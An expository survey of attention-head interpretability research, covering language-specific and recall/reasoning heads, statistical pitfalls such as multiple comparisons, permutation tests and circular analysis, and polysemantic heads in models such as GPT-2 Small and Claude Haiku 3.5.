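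Liu and colleagues therefore ran a more demanding test. They removed each language's heads in turn and measured the rise in perplexity on every language. For almost every language, perplexity rose most when they removed that language's own heads. Each set of heads serves as a control for the others, because the heads in every set scored highly in some language.

### Comparing harm on different scales

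The columns of the grid are easier to interpret than the rows. Within a column, the text is the same and only the removed heads change. A row shows the effect of removing the same heads on different languages. This comparison is needed to show that the heads matter more for one language than another, but the languages start from very different perplexities.

In Aya, for example, removing the Hindi heads raises perplexity on Hindi by 1.19 (from 2.89 to 4.08), and removing the Portuguese heads raises perplexity on Portuguese by 4.6 (from 11.2 to 15.8). The second rise is almost four times as large. Since perplexity is the exponential of the loss, the rise in loss is the logarithm of the ratio between the two perplexities:

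$$\Delta L = \ln\frac{4.08}{2.89} \approx 0.34 \qquad\qquad \Delta L = \ln\frac{15.8}{11.2} \approx 0.34$$

The unit is the nat, which is used for loss when the logarithm is natural. The harm per token was almost exactly the same for the two languages. A grid of raw perplexity rises can even reverse the order of the languages within a row. If removing the Hindi heads also raised perplexity on Portuguese from 11.2 to 12.6, the raw rise would be 1.4, more than the 1.19 for Hindi. In nats, the harm to Portuguese would be only 0.12, about a third of the harm to Hindi.

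Converting to nats still leaves a problem, because the amount of text per token varies between languages. If a sentence takes 40 tokens in Hindi and its translation takes 25 in Portuguese, a rise of 0.34 nats per token adds 13.6 nats to the Hindi sentence and 8.5 to the Portuguese one.

*Apples to Apples?* (2026) shows how strongly token counts can distort comparisons between languages. It tested 50 small models, each trained on one of ten languages with one of five vocabulary sizes, using the same content in every language. Average loss per token was lower when the tokenizer produced more tokens (a rank correlation of −0.93), so splitting text into more pieces made a model look better. Total loss on a sentence had no significant correlation with the number of tokens, characters or bytes. The paper therefore recommends comparing total loss on sentences with the same meaning. This approach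 would also suit Liu and colleagues' grid, which could use the rise in total loss on translated sentences instead of the rise in perplexity on unrelated articles.

Masking random heads can also lower a model's accuracy more in one language than in another. Patel, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models*, masked 25 random heads in Llama-3.1-8B and gave it arithmetic word problems. Accuracy fell from 73.2% to 69.2% in English but from 48.0% to 27.2% in Swahili. Because the heads were chosen at random, the larger drop in Swahili does not show that they specialise in Swahili. On another benchmark, random masking barely affected the Swahili score but lowered the German score by 8 points, so the random-masking baseline needs to be measured separately for each language and task.

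### Masking heads one at a time on matched questions

In *Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?*, Naufil (2026) masked 384 heads in a compressed version of Aya-23-8B, one at a time, covering 32 heads in each of 12 late layers. With each head masked, the model answered 500 English questions about short passages and the same 500 questions in Hindi. GPT-3.5 judged whether each answer matched the correct one. Naufil then sorted the heads by whether masking them affected performance in only English, only Hindi, both languages or neither.

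The matched questions are the main strength of this design. With unrelated questions, a head that helps with dates might look like an English head just because the English set had more questions about dates. When both sets include a question about who directed the same music video, the topic and the required reasoning are nearly the same.

Translation can still introduce differences. In a test by Patel and colleagues, one English sentence mistakenly says that a man can't "dive a car". The German and Chinese versions use the word for driving, while the Swahili and Afrikaans versions use the word for diving.

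The weakness of Naufil's study is the size of the effects it tries to detect. If a model's true accuracy is 50%, its score on 500 questions has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{500}} \approx 0.022$$

or about 2.2 percentage points. The error is smaller when accuracy is closer to 0 or 100%. Asking the same questions before and after masking also helps, because only answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right affect the difference.

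Small differences are still unreliable. Suppose masking a head makes 12 correct answers wrong and 6 wrong answers correct on the English questions. Accuracy falls by 1.2 points, but if each of the 18 changes were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 24% of the time. If the same head had no net effect on the Hindi questions, Naufil's scheme would label it an English head. He reports no error bars or significance tests, so the labels for individual heads are uncertain. A change in one language and none in the other can easily arise from noise, so a proper test would check whether the two changes differ by more than chance would explain.

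One of his examples suggests another explanation for some of the effects. A passage about uranium says that insoluble compounds are the more serious hazard, and the unmasked model answers correctly. Masking any one of eight heads changes the answer to "soluble uranium compounds". It is unlikely that all eight heads handle this distinction. The model was probably already close to choosing the wrong answer, so many small disturbances could change its answer.

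Naufil's results are also hard to compare with those of Liu and colleagues, because he tested only late layers and they found most of the important heads in the lower layers. He limited his tests to late layers to finish the project sooner.

### What else differs between languages

Even a reliable difference between Hindi and English would not show that a head responds to the language itself. The Wikipedias in the two languages cover different topics, which raises the same problem as comparing code with prose. The languages also use different scripts, the tokenizer splits them differently, and the training data contained much more of one than the other.

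Translated text controls for topic but not for the other differences between languages. Serbian would be useful for testing the effect of script, because it is written in both Cyrillic and Latin letters. A researcher could convert the same articles from one alphabet to the other and repeat the ablation. If removing the supposed Serbian heads harmed only the Cyrillic version, the heads would depend on the script or its tokens rather than on Serbian. Changing the prompts cannot control for the amount of training data. Controlling for it would require models trained on equal amounts of matched text, like those that *Apples to Apples?* evaluated.

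Grammar can also explain why a head matters more in one language. In *The Same But Different*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) gave Qwen2-0.5B-instruct prompts such as "Now I walk. Yesterday I also", where English needs "walked" but Chinese repeats the same verb form. Head 4 in layer 19 was often active in English and rarely in Chinese. Its output mostly promoted English past-tense verbs, but it also promoted Chinese verbs with a suffix that marks a completed action.

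When Zhang and colleagues removed heads 4 and 5, the rank of the correct English past-tense verb hardly changed, but the present-tense form moved up by an average of 83 places. The two heads therefore seem to suppress the present tense. Head 4 appears to respond to past tense or completed action, so "English head" would be a poor description of it. Testing it in Spanish or German, which also mark the past tense on verbs, would help to show whether it responds to tense rather than to English.

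### Do related languages share heads?

Liu and colleagues' selection excludes heads that are important in every language, but it can keep heads that are important in several. A head in the top 2% for both Spanish and Portuguese could be in both languages' sets of specific heads. If related languages share heads, the paper's grid should show that removing the Spanish heads from Aya harms Portuguese more than removing the Korean heads does. Both figures are in the same column, so they are directly comparable.

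Studies of other tasks have found that even unrelated languages share many heads. Patel and colleagues looked for retrieval heads, which copy information from earlier in a long text, in English, German, Chinese, Swahili and Afrikaans. Depending on the model, 41 to 58% of the retrieval heads were shared by all five languages, and 12 to 26% appeared in only one. These percentages depend on the cut-off, since a head counts as a retrieval head in a language if it scores at least 0.01 there. A head that scores 0.011 in English and 0.009 in the other four languages would count as English-only.

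Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Interlingua Hypothesis*, studied translation in Aya-23-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. They estimated how much each head's output raises the probability of the correct translation for all 56 source-target pairs among eight languages. Nine of Llama's ten strongest heads ranked in the top 30 for every pair. Pairs involving Hindi and Hebrew differed more from the rest. Brinton and colleagues warn that effect sizes are not comparable across languages, because the model starts with a different probability for each translation, so they rely on the heads' rankings and whether the effects are positive or negative.

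These results are compatible with those of Liu and colleagues. Brinton and colleagues measured heads at the last token of the prompt, just before the translation begins, while LAHIS covers the prediction of whole articles. The same model could use shared heads to carry meaning between languages and more language-specific heads to predict the details of each language.

A shared head can also do something different for each language. In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) looked for the heads that signal which language a model should translate into. They made the target language unclear by giving the model example translations into a mixture of languages, then replaced one head's output with its average output on prompts with a consistent target language. In Gemma-3-12B, only 5 to 10 heads did much to restore the right next word, and they were largely the same heads for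 translation between English and ten other languages.

The output of the strongest of these heads depended on the target language. For most pairs of target languages, the outputs were no more alike than the head's output on unrelated text. The exceptions included Portuguese and Spanish, Spanish and French, and Japanese and Chinese. The first two pairs are closely related. Japanese and Chinese are not, but they share many written characters. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that either script or relatedness could explain the similarity. Testing Hindi and Urdu, which are closely related but use different scripts, would help to separate the two explanations.

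### Changing the output by adjusting the heads

Liu and colleagues also tested whether adjusting language-specific heads can steer a model. Their prompts gave Alice one occupation in one language and a different occupation in another, then asked for her occupation in English. The models usually gave the second occupation, perhaps because it was closer to the question. Strengthening the heads for the first language, or removing those for the second, made the models choose the first occupation about 10 percentage points more often and the second about 12 points less often.

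This suggests that the heads affect how much a model uses text in a particular language. However, Liu and colleagues tried four gate settings (0, 2, 3 and 5) and reported only the one with the strongest effect, so the reported effect is probably exaggerated. Adjusting random heads by the same amounts would show how much of the shift comes from disturbing the model in general.

A second experiment addressed Mistral-7B's tendency to summarise foreign-language articles in English. Removing between 1% and 5% of heads, chosen for their importance in English, raised the share of Vietnamese articles summarised in Vietnamese from 35% to 100%, and the share of Thai articles summarised in Thai from 78% to 100%. This is more convincing evidence that the heads promote English output, although the experiment used only 100 articles per language and the number of heads removed varied between languages.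 The summaries' BERTScores also rose, but much of that gain may come from scoring Vietnamese summaries, rather than English ones, against Vietnamese references.

The last experiment is weaker evidence of specialisation. Liu and colleagues trained only the gates on each language's top 2% of heads, 14 to 20 numbers, using 200 questions about short passages. Accuracy rose by about 5 points on average, about 4 points more than when they trained gates on random heads. But this time they included the language-general heads. The largest gain was for English in Mistral, from 44.9% to 60.1%, but training gates on random heads also raised that score, to 52.8%. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from learning the format of the task, which would help in any language.

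## Recall questions against reasoning questions, and differences that arise by chance

In *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that respond differently to questions that take a stored fact, such as "What is the capital of France?", and questions that take several steps of inference, such as logic puzzles. The experiments used only Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The abstract also names the Llama 3 and Mistral families, but the conclusion lists them as future work. With only 60 prompts, 30 of each kind, and hundreds of heads, some large differences will appear by chance.

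### Recall and reasoning in Qwen2.5

Fartale and colleagues recorded the model's activity at the last token of each prompt. Their measures included the length of the residual stream vector and how widely each head spread its attention. They compared the two groups of prompts with the Mann–Whitney U test, which ranks all the values and tests whether one group's values rank higher than chance would explain. They also reported Cohen's d, the difference between the two means divided by the standard deviation.

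Of the model's 784 heads, 583 (74%) showed a consistent preference. The study labelled 239 of these as recall heads, 219 as reasoning heads and 125 as mixed. A label counted as consistent if it held in at least four of five cross-validation folds.

The paper describes early layers as supporting recall and later layers as supporting reasoning, but its list of consistent layers fits this description poorly. Counting from zero, the reasoning layers are 1, 2 and 18, and the 15 recall layers range from 3 to 25.

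The researchers then disabled the recall layers, heads and neurons together, which reduced accuracy by 15% on recall and 2% on reasoning. Disabling the reasoning components reduced accuracy by 14% on reasoning and 3% on recall, and disabling random components of equal size reduced it by about 2% on each. The results reveal little about the heads because the researchers disabled layers and neurons with them, although testing both sets on both tasks is a good design.

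The number of questions is also small. If the test used the same 30 questions per task, each question counted for 3.3 percentage points, so a 15-point fall means four or five fewer correct answers. A 2-point fall would be less than one question, so the figures must be relative changes or averages over several runs. The paper gives the main fall as 15% ± 3%, but the standard error from having only 30 questions would be about 6.5 points.

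In *Cognitive Mirrors*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a much larger set of 3,402 short questions, each labelled with one of eight functions. They separated recall of stored knowledge from retrieval, which means finding information in the prompt. In Llama-3.1-8B, fewer than 7% of heads had an importance score above 0.001. This is consistent with the 74% in Qwen, because a head can differ detectably between two sets of prompts without mattering much to either.

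Ma and colleagues masked heads and counted the answers that stayed close to the originals. On recall questions, 38% of answers stayed close when they masked the recall heads, 33% when they masked the retrieval heads, and 84% when they masked random heads. The recall heads were still selective, since masking them left 75% of answers to retrieval questions close to the originals. The retrieval heads mattered for recall as well as retrieval in this model, but in Qwen3-8B, masking them harmed recall no more than masking random heads did.

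### What else separates a puzzle from a short question

Some of Fartale and colleagues' reasoning prompts came from linguistics olympiads. In their example, the model is given seven sentences in Chickasaw, a Native American language, with English translations, and has to translate three more sentences into Chickasaw. This prompt differs from "What is the capital of France?" in length, layout, language, repetition and difficulty. If the model can't solve the puzzle, its activity may not reflect successful reasoning.

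Length alone can change how widely a head spreads its attention. One of the study's measures was entropy:

$$H_t = -\sum_j A_{t,j}\,\ln A_{t,j}$$

A head that attends equally to every token has an entropy of $\ln 8 \approx 2.1$ on a prompt of eight tokens and $\ln 200 \approx 5.3$ on a prompt of 200. The study reports that recall heads focus narrowly and reasoning heads attend broadly, but prompt length could produce this difference if the reasoning prompts were longer.

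The other reasoning prompts came from templates based on the same facts as the recall questions. One states that Paris is the French capital and that France is in Europe, then asks which continent Paris is in. The paper describes these pairs as equal in length, but this prompt has 17 words and its recall counterpart has six. The prompt also contains the answer, "Europe", so a head that copies words from it could help produce the answer without any reasoning. In Ma and colleagues' terms, the pairs may contrast recall with retrieval.

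A better control would put the Chickasaw sentences in front of both questions. One prompt would then ask for a translation and the other for the capital of France, and the two prompts would have nearly the same length, layout and vocabulary. Heads that still responded differently would be better candidates for specialisation, although the questions would differ in difficulty.

### How large a difference can chance produce?

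Suppose that a model has 1,024 heads and that none of them responds differently to recall and reasoning. A researcher measures every head on 30 prompts of each kind and calls a difference significant if chance would produce one at least as large 5% of the time. On average,

$$1{,}024 \times 0.05 \approx 51$$

heads will pass. If a head's activity varies between prompts with standard deviation $\sigma$, the standard error of the difference between its two means is

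$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{30} + \frac{1}{30}} \approx 0.258\,\sigma$$

The size of the largest difference follows from the number of heads. Let $p$ be the probability that one head's difference exceeds $m$ standard errors in either direction. If the heads are independent, the chance that none of them exceeds $m$ is $(1-p)^{1024}$. This equals one half when $p \approx 0.00068$, which for a normal distribution means $m \approx 3.4$. The average maximum is slightly higher, and estimating $\sigma$ from the prompts raises it a little more, so 3.5 is a reasonable round figure. In standard deviations, the largest difference is therefore about

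$$3.5 \times 0.258 \approx 0.9$$

Researchers conventionally call a Cohen's d above 0.8 large, so a value of 0.9 looks like a strong effect. Between 50 and 60 of these heads would also exceed 0.5, which Fartale and colleagues call a medium effect.

Real heads are not independent because they read from the same residual stream. As an extreme case, suppose the 1,024 heads form 64 groups of 16, and the heads in each group always respond identically. The table compares this with the independent case.

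| | Independent heads | 64 groups of 16 identical heads |
|---|---|---|
| Average number that pass at 5% | 51 | 51 |
| Standard deviation of that number | 7 | 28 |
| Average largest difference, in standard errors | about 3.5 | about 2.6 |
| Threshold that keeps the chance of any false positive at 5%, in standard errors | 4.06 | 3.35 |

Correlation doesn't change the average number of false positives, but it makes the number much less predictable. In the grouped model, 80 or more heads would pass about 20% of the time. A researcher might take the agreement among 80 heads as strong evidence, even though it came from only five coincidences.

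This kind of chance can't explain the 583 heads in Qwen. A 5% threshold would select about 39 of its 784 heads by chance, and Fartale and colleagues used a stricter one. Differences between the prompts and any dependence among prompts from the same template are more likely explanations.

### Correcting for the number of heads

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 1,024 heads, a threshold of 0.05 becomes about 0.00005, so a difference must exceed 4.06 standard errors. This keeps the chance of any false positives below 5%, whether or not the heads are correlated.

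The drawback is that many real differences go undetected. With 30 prompts per side, a head whose true difference is 0.8 standard deviations would pass only about 17% of the time. Raising this to 80% would take about 75 prompts per side.

Controlling the false-discovery rate is less strict. The usual method, by Benjamini and Hochberg, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which

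$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{M}\,q$$

where $M$ is the number of heads and $q$ is the share of false discoveries the researcher will accept. The first $k$ heads pass. Rivière and Trott used this kind of control when they matched heads to disambiguation over training. Fartale and colleagues set $q$ at 0.01, which would mean about six false discoveries among 583 heads, if the test's assumptions hold.

The guarantee applies to the average over repeated experiments and doesn't identify which heads on a particular list are false discoveries. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) applied a related method to features from a sparse autoencoder and suggested reporting that at most 10% of its 129 discoveries are false, which is slightly too strong because any single list can contain more. The Benjamini–Hochberg method also assumes that the tests are independent or positively correlated in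 certain ways, and the version that works under any correlation is considerably stricter.

Neither correction removes a confound. *The Anxiety of Influence* (2026) looked in GPT-2 Small for heads that detect whether a token has appeared before. Four of the 144 heads were candidates after Bonferroni correction. Further controls showed that one of them attended strongly to all the earlier text, repeated or not, so its response was real but it had been wrongly labelled as a detector of repeated tokens.

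### Shuffling the labels

A permutation test estimates the effect of chance from the data. The researcher shuffles the labels "recall" and "reasoning" among the 60 prompts, recomputes the difference for every head and records the largest one. After 1,000 shuffles, a head passes if its real difference exceeds 95% of those maxima. Each shuffle keeps all the heads' responses to a prompt together, so the threshold accounts for correlations between heads. In the table's two models, the threshold would be about 4.06 and 3.35 standard errors, whereas a Bonferroni correction would require 4.06 in both.

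*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) used this test on thousands of features. The largest real difference between two sets of prompts was 31.55. Across 200 shuffles, the largest difference averaged 1.43 and never reached the real value.

Shuffling needs no further runs of the model if the researcher has saved the activity. But with $B$ random shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$, so 20 shuffles can't give a value below about 0.048.

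The test must also repeat the search for the best heads. *The Anxiety of Influence* picked the four highest-scoring heads and compared them with 10,000 random groups of four, none of which had such a high average score. The top four of 144 random numbers would almost certainly pass the same test, because GPT-2 Small's 144 heads form about 17 million possible groups of four. Shuffling which tokens count as repeated, then choosing the top heads again after each shuffle, would avoid this problem.

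Shuffling the labels can't reveal a confound such as length, because it also breaks the link between length and the labels. A copy of the model with random weights is more useful. If its heads also distinguish puzzles from short questions, training can't be the reason. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends such controls. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Without correction for multiple tests, the standard analysis found brain activity related to the emotions in the photographs.

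The paper produced a similar result with a randomised BERT and 300 film reviews. Several of the model's internal measurements appeared to correlate with whether a review was positive. Multiple-comparison correction should remove those correlations, but it won't remove an effect that is large compared with chance but no larger than in a randomised model.

Random controls can do surprisingly well elsewhere in interpretability. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed parts of sparse autoencoders at random values and compared them with fully trained ones. The partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, and the trained ones scored 0.90. When the researchers used the features to edit the model's behaviour, the partly random versions scored 0.73 and the trained ones 0.72. A high score on either test is therefore weak evidence that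 training found meaningful features.

### Prompts from the same template

All these calculations assume that each prompt provides separate evidence. "What is the capital of France?" and "What is the capital of Peru?" share almost all their words, so a head that responds to one will probably respond to the other. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* (Lazic, 2010) describes the general error of treating related observations as independent.

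Suppose the 30 prompts on each side come from three templates with ten prompts each, and responses within a template have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of each side's mean is then larger than under independence by a factor of

$$1 + (10 - 1)\times 0.5 = 5.5$$

so 30 prompts provide about as much information as five or six independent ones. A test that ignored this would let through more than 400 of the 1,024 heads at the 5% threshold, even if none were specialised.

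The remedy is to treat the template as the unit of analysis, either by averaging over its prompts or by resampling whole templates. This requires many templates, which take longer to write than new country names. With three templates per side, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels, and swapping the two labels leaves the absolute difference unchanged, so a two-sided permutation test can't give a p-value below 0.1.

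*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) shows how much this can matter. It studies an early stage of training at which Pythia models complete the earlier example about Mary and John with the repeated name, "John", instead of "Mary". Replacing the outputs of heads that promoted the repeated name helped in all four models tested. On a stricter measure, which also required the right name to gain on an unrelated third name, all four estimates were positive, but only two of the four 95% intervals excluded zero when the researchers resampled templates as well as individual prompts.

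### Choosing heads and measuring them on the same prompts

If a researcher picks the head with the largest difference and reports that difference as its effect, the estimate will be too large. In the model with no specialised heads, the selected head shows a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations on the original prompts and, on average, zero on new ones. The difference will usually shrink on new prompts even for a head that really does respond differently, because that head was probably selected partly by luck.

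Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues used brain scans to demonstrate the problem in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*. They selected measurement points using all their data, then tested whether those points could identify the task a person was doing. Accuracy exceeded 90%, but it was just as high on random noise. When they selected the points on separate data, accuracy at identifying the task fell to chance for both the noise and the real recordings.

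Correcting for multiple tests does not solve this. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a region that was equally active in conditions A and B and inactive in D. They located it by comparing A with D, using a proper correction, then tested A against B on the same data. They found a difference in 20 of 100 runs, four times as often as they should have, because the selection favoured points where noise had raised activity in A.

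The solution is to choose heads using one set of prompts and measure them on another. Splitting 60 prompts in half leaves 15 recall and 15 reasoning prompts for each stage. This raises the standard error from 0.258 to 0.365 standard deviations, so the researcher is more likely to choose the wrong heads. But a researcher who chooses a single head can test it on the second half without correcting for the other 1,023.

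Cross-validation does not automatically provide this separation. Fartale and colleagues used five folds. If each fold left out 12 of the 60 prompts and classified the heads on the other 48, any two folds shared 36 prompts. A chance difference would then often appear in four of the five folds.

Dahiya and Blondin used four separate sets of prompts. They selected heads on the first, ranked them on the second and fixed the list before the final test on the third, which used different names and templates. The replacement outputs came from the fourth.

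In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) selected eight heads in Pythia-410M using long strings of repeated letters, then ablated them while the model read English text and judged which of two claims had more supporting reports. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads from the same layers. Li and colleagues acknowledge that in their experiments with letters, the separate selection and evaluation batches contained identical prompts for three of the four letter arrangements, which makes those experiments less independent than the separate batches suggest.

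### Significant in one context and not in the other

Suppose ablating a head makes a model lose six correct answers on 30 recall questions and one on 30 reasoning questions, and gain none on either. If each change were equally likely to be a loss or a gain, a split as uneven as six to none would have a p-value of 0.03. The single loss on reasoning is far from significant. These two results don't show that the head is selective for recall, because neither test compares the effect on recall with the effect on reasoning.

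But that claim requires a test of the difference between six and one. If the seven errors were equally likely to fall on any of the 60 questions, a split at least this uneven would occur about 10% of the time, so these results don't establish that the head is selective, though it may be.

When the effects are averages, such as rises in loss, the test compares their difference with its own standard error:

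$$z = \frac{\Delta_{\text{recall}} - \Delta_{\text{reasoning}}}{\sqrt{SE_{\text{recall}}^2 + SE_{\text{reasoning}}^2}}$$

If ablation raises the loss by 0.10 on recall and 0.05 on reasoning, each with a standard error of 0.04, the recall effect is significant ($z = 2.5$) and the reasoning effect isn't ($z = 1.25$). The difference between the two effects isn't significant either ($z = 0.88$). This calculation assumes that the two sets of prompts are independent. For matched pairs, the researcher should compute the difference within each pair instead.

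Nieuwenhuis, Forstmann and Wagenmakers (2011), in *Erroneous analyses of interactions in neuroscience*, found this mistake in 79 of the 157 papers where it could have arisen. In one form they describe, which closely resembles the problem with heads, researchers damage several brain areas, find a significant effect for only one and call that area specific to the task. Researchers likewise need to compare a head between contexts and with other heads before calling it unusually selective.

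### How stable is the list of heads?

Even with enough prompts to detect an effect, a different sample of prompts may produce a different list of important components. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this variation for circuits, the networks of components that researchers identify as responsible for a behaviour. They studied the connections between components instead of whole heads, in GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B.

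In GPT-2 Small, the exact effect of changing a connection varied between prompts, with a standard deviation of about half the mean. Averaging over 30 independent prompts reduces the standard error to about 9% of the mean, so this variation is not a serious problem by itself. When the effect was estimated with a common approximation based on slopes, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean. Liu and colleagues' language scores use a similar approximation but average over much more text.

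Small errors in scores matter more when a researcher uses the scores to make a list, because components near the cut-off can easily move on or off the list. Méloux and colleagues repeated the selection on 100 resampled versions of each dataset. They compared the resulting circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of connections that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The index averaged 0.56, which for two lists of 100 items would mean about 72 in common. The average was higher for newly generated datasets (0.79) and paraphrased prompts (0.80).

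Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting this overlap and tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. They also found that changing the method could matter far more than resampling. In one Llama model, changing how the analysis combined scores and replaced activations reduced the overlap with a typical circuit to 0.09.

Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, found a similar contrast for heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model for images and text. Two random halves of the same data had 96 to 99 of their top 100 heads in common. But when they measured attention from different tokens, such as the words of the question instead of the last token, typically only 49 of the top 100 stayed the same.

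They also compared their chosen heads with many random sets of heads from the same layers. The effect of steering attention in individual random sets ranged from −0.34 to +0.84, so comparing with just one set could make almost any group of heads look important or useless.

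## Heads observed across ordinary text

A head can pass all these statistical tests and still have a misleading label, because a contrast covers only the contexts the researcher thought to include. Researchers can check the label by running the model on a large, unselected sample of text and looking at everything the head does there. Such checks have changed the descriptions of several well-known heads. Some also had unrelated functions in other contexts, while others had a single function broader than their label.

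### A head with at least three functions

Head 1.4 (layer 1, head 4, counting from zero) belongs to a small research model with four attention layers and no multi-layer perceptrons. On prompts containing Python documentation, it seemed to attend to the previous few tokens at some positions and to act as an induction head at others.

In 2023, researchers examined the head on 5,000 prompts from the model's training data, a mixture of web text and code. They collected about 5 million rows of its attention pattern, where a row is the weights that one token gives to the tokens it can attend to. They assigned a row to a behaviour only if that behaviour accounted for at least 95% of the pattern, and otherwise labelled it unknown. The most common behaviour was attention to the preceding few tokens. Inactivity, in which the head attended to the markers at the start and end of a text, was the second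 most common category, and unknown rows were the third.

The 95% rule makes the classified rows reliable, but "unknown" rows can still follow a pattern. At two tokens that combine a newline with indentation, about 87% of rows were unknown. In most of these, the head probably attended from one indented line break to another with deeper indentation, a pattern the researchers hadn't defined in advance.

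They then wrote code-like prompts for three behaviours. At the token where each behaviour should occur, they redirected all of the head's attention to the starting marker and checked whether the model still predicted the correct next token.

| Behaviour | Prompts | Correct top prediction, intact | Correct top prediction, redirected | Mean probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 120 | 93% | 25% | 0.28 → 0.09 |
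| Deeper indentation | 50 | 100% | 4% | 0.55 → 0.11 |
| Preceding tokens | 50 | 100% | 80% | 0.87 → 0.40 |

Redirecting attention at other tokens in the same prompts made little difference, so the damage depended on what the head did at the chosen token. Accuracy fell least on the preceding-token prompts. The correct token usually still ranked first there, but its lead shrank and its probability more than halved.

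The results show that the model relies on one head for three kinds of prediction, but not how often that head matters in ordinary code, because the prompts came from templates written to trigger each behaviour. A researcher who had used only the indentation prompts would have seen accuracy fall from 100% to 4% and might have called the head an indentation head. As *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) points out, ablating a polysemantic head can show that it is important without showing which function it serves.

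In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) measured how a head's effect divides between its functions in a larger model, Pythia-1.4B. A successor head turns an item in a series into the next one, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday" or "1" into "2". They identified these heads from their weights, by calculating which item in the series a head would promote most if it attended only to a given item. They then ran the model on 128 random passages from the Pile and replaced the direct contribution of the model's strongest successor head with that head's average contribution.

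Succession accounted for only 38.2% of the head's reduction in loss. Another 28.7% came from predictions that fitted none of the categories. The remaining third came from copying, acronyms such as "AP" after "access points (", and "greater-than" predictions such as "third" after "first". The greater-than predictions may be an imprecise form of succession, because the head's weights favour later items in a series over earlier ones, but the acronyms are harder to explain that way.

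### A survey of every head in GPT-2 Small

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for the functions of all 144 heads in GPT-2 Small without choosing a task first. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each layer. At every token, each of the layer's 12 heads produces a weighted sum of values, a vector of 64 numbers. Joining the 12 vectors end to end gives a vector $z$ of 768 numbers, which the autoencoder approximates as

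$$z \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

$b$ is a constant vector, each $d_i$ is a fixed unit vector, and each $f_i$ is nonnegative. Each $d_i$ represents a feature, and $f_i$ measures how active that feature is at the token. Training keeps most features at zero, so on average only 3 to 21 are active at once, depending on the layer. The passages that activate a feature often have something obvious in common, such as being part of a question.

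Each direction consists of 12 slices of 64 numbers, one for each head. Kissane and colleagues used the lengths of the slices to estimate how much of feature $i$ comes from head $k$:

$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k} \rVert}{\sum_j \lVert d_{i,j} \rVert}$$

If a feature's slice has length 0.8 for one head, 0.6 for another and zero for the rest, the two heads score 0.57 and 0.43.

For every head, they took the ten features with the highest scores and read the text that activated them. In 14 heads, all ten features were closely related. The other 130, about 90%, had features that seemed unrelated, so they estimated that at least 90% of the heads have several roles. But in eight of these 130 heads, only one or two features didn't fit with the rest, and in another four the features fell neatly into two categories.

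Kissane and colleagues found autoencoder features suggesting that head 10.2 copied digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and also helped to complete web addresses. To check the method without using the autoencoder, they wrote prompts for each task and ablated every head in layer 10 in turn. Ablating head 10.2 raised the loss most on both tasks.

The 90% estimate could still be too low or too high. Ten features are a small sample, and all ten could reflect a head's main function and miss its rarer ones. Kissane and colleagues therefore treat the 14 heads only as candidates for having a single role.

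An autoencoder can divide one function into many features. In a two-layer model, Kissane and colleagues found hundreds of features that each predict one particular token by induction. One is active when "board" followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. These features are clearly related, but the connection may be less obvious when the function is more abstract. All ten features for head 5.10 in GPT-2 Small tracked the topic of the text and promoted words that suited it. Kissane and colleagues counted the head as having several roles because some of the topics were unrelated, but acknowledged that it could be a general context head.

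The survey also distinguished between two heads already labelled as induction heads, 5.1 and 5.5. The features for 5.1 mostly required a match of at least two tokens. On random tokens, 5.1's average attention to the token that induction would predict was below 0.3 when one token matched and above 0.7 when two or more did. Head 5.5's average was already about 0.7 when one token matched. On ordinary text, breaking the longer match reduced 5.1's average attention from 0.55 to 0.05, while 5.5 still averaged 0.43. Both heads should score well on the usual repeated-block test, because almost every match in it is long.

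### Three heads in Claude Haiku 3.5

In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) built a tool for viewing a head's attention and outputs across many texts, and used it on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. Two of the heads they studied already had labels from narrow tasks.

One was a line-width head. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how the model determines where to break a line. They removed the line breaks from prose and rewrapped it to a fixed maximum line length, between 15 and 150 characters. In this text, the head attended from each newline to an earlier one, which helped the model compute the line width.

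Luger and colleagues found that the head had two other behaviours on ordinary text. The tokenizer splits years from 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, so "1776" becomes "1" and "776", and the head attended from "776" to "1". It also attended between the parts of split words, such as from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". These two behaviours and the line-width behaviour accounted for most of the examples.

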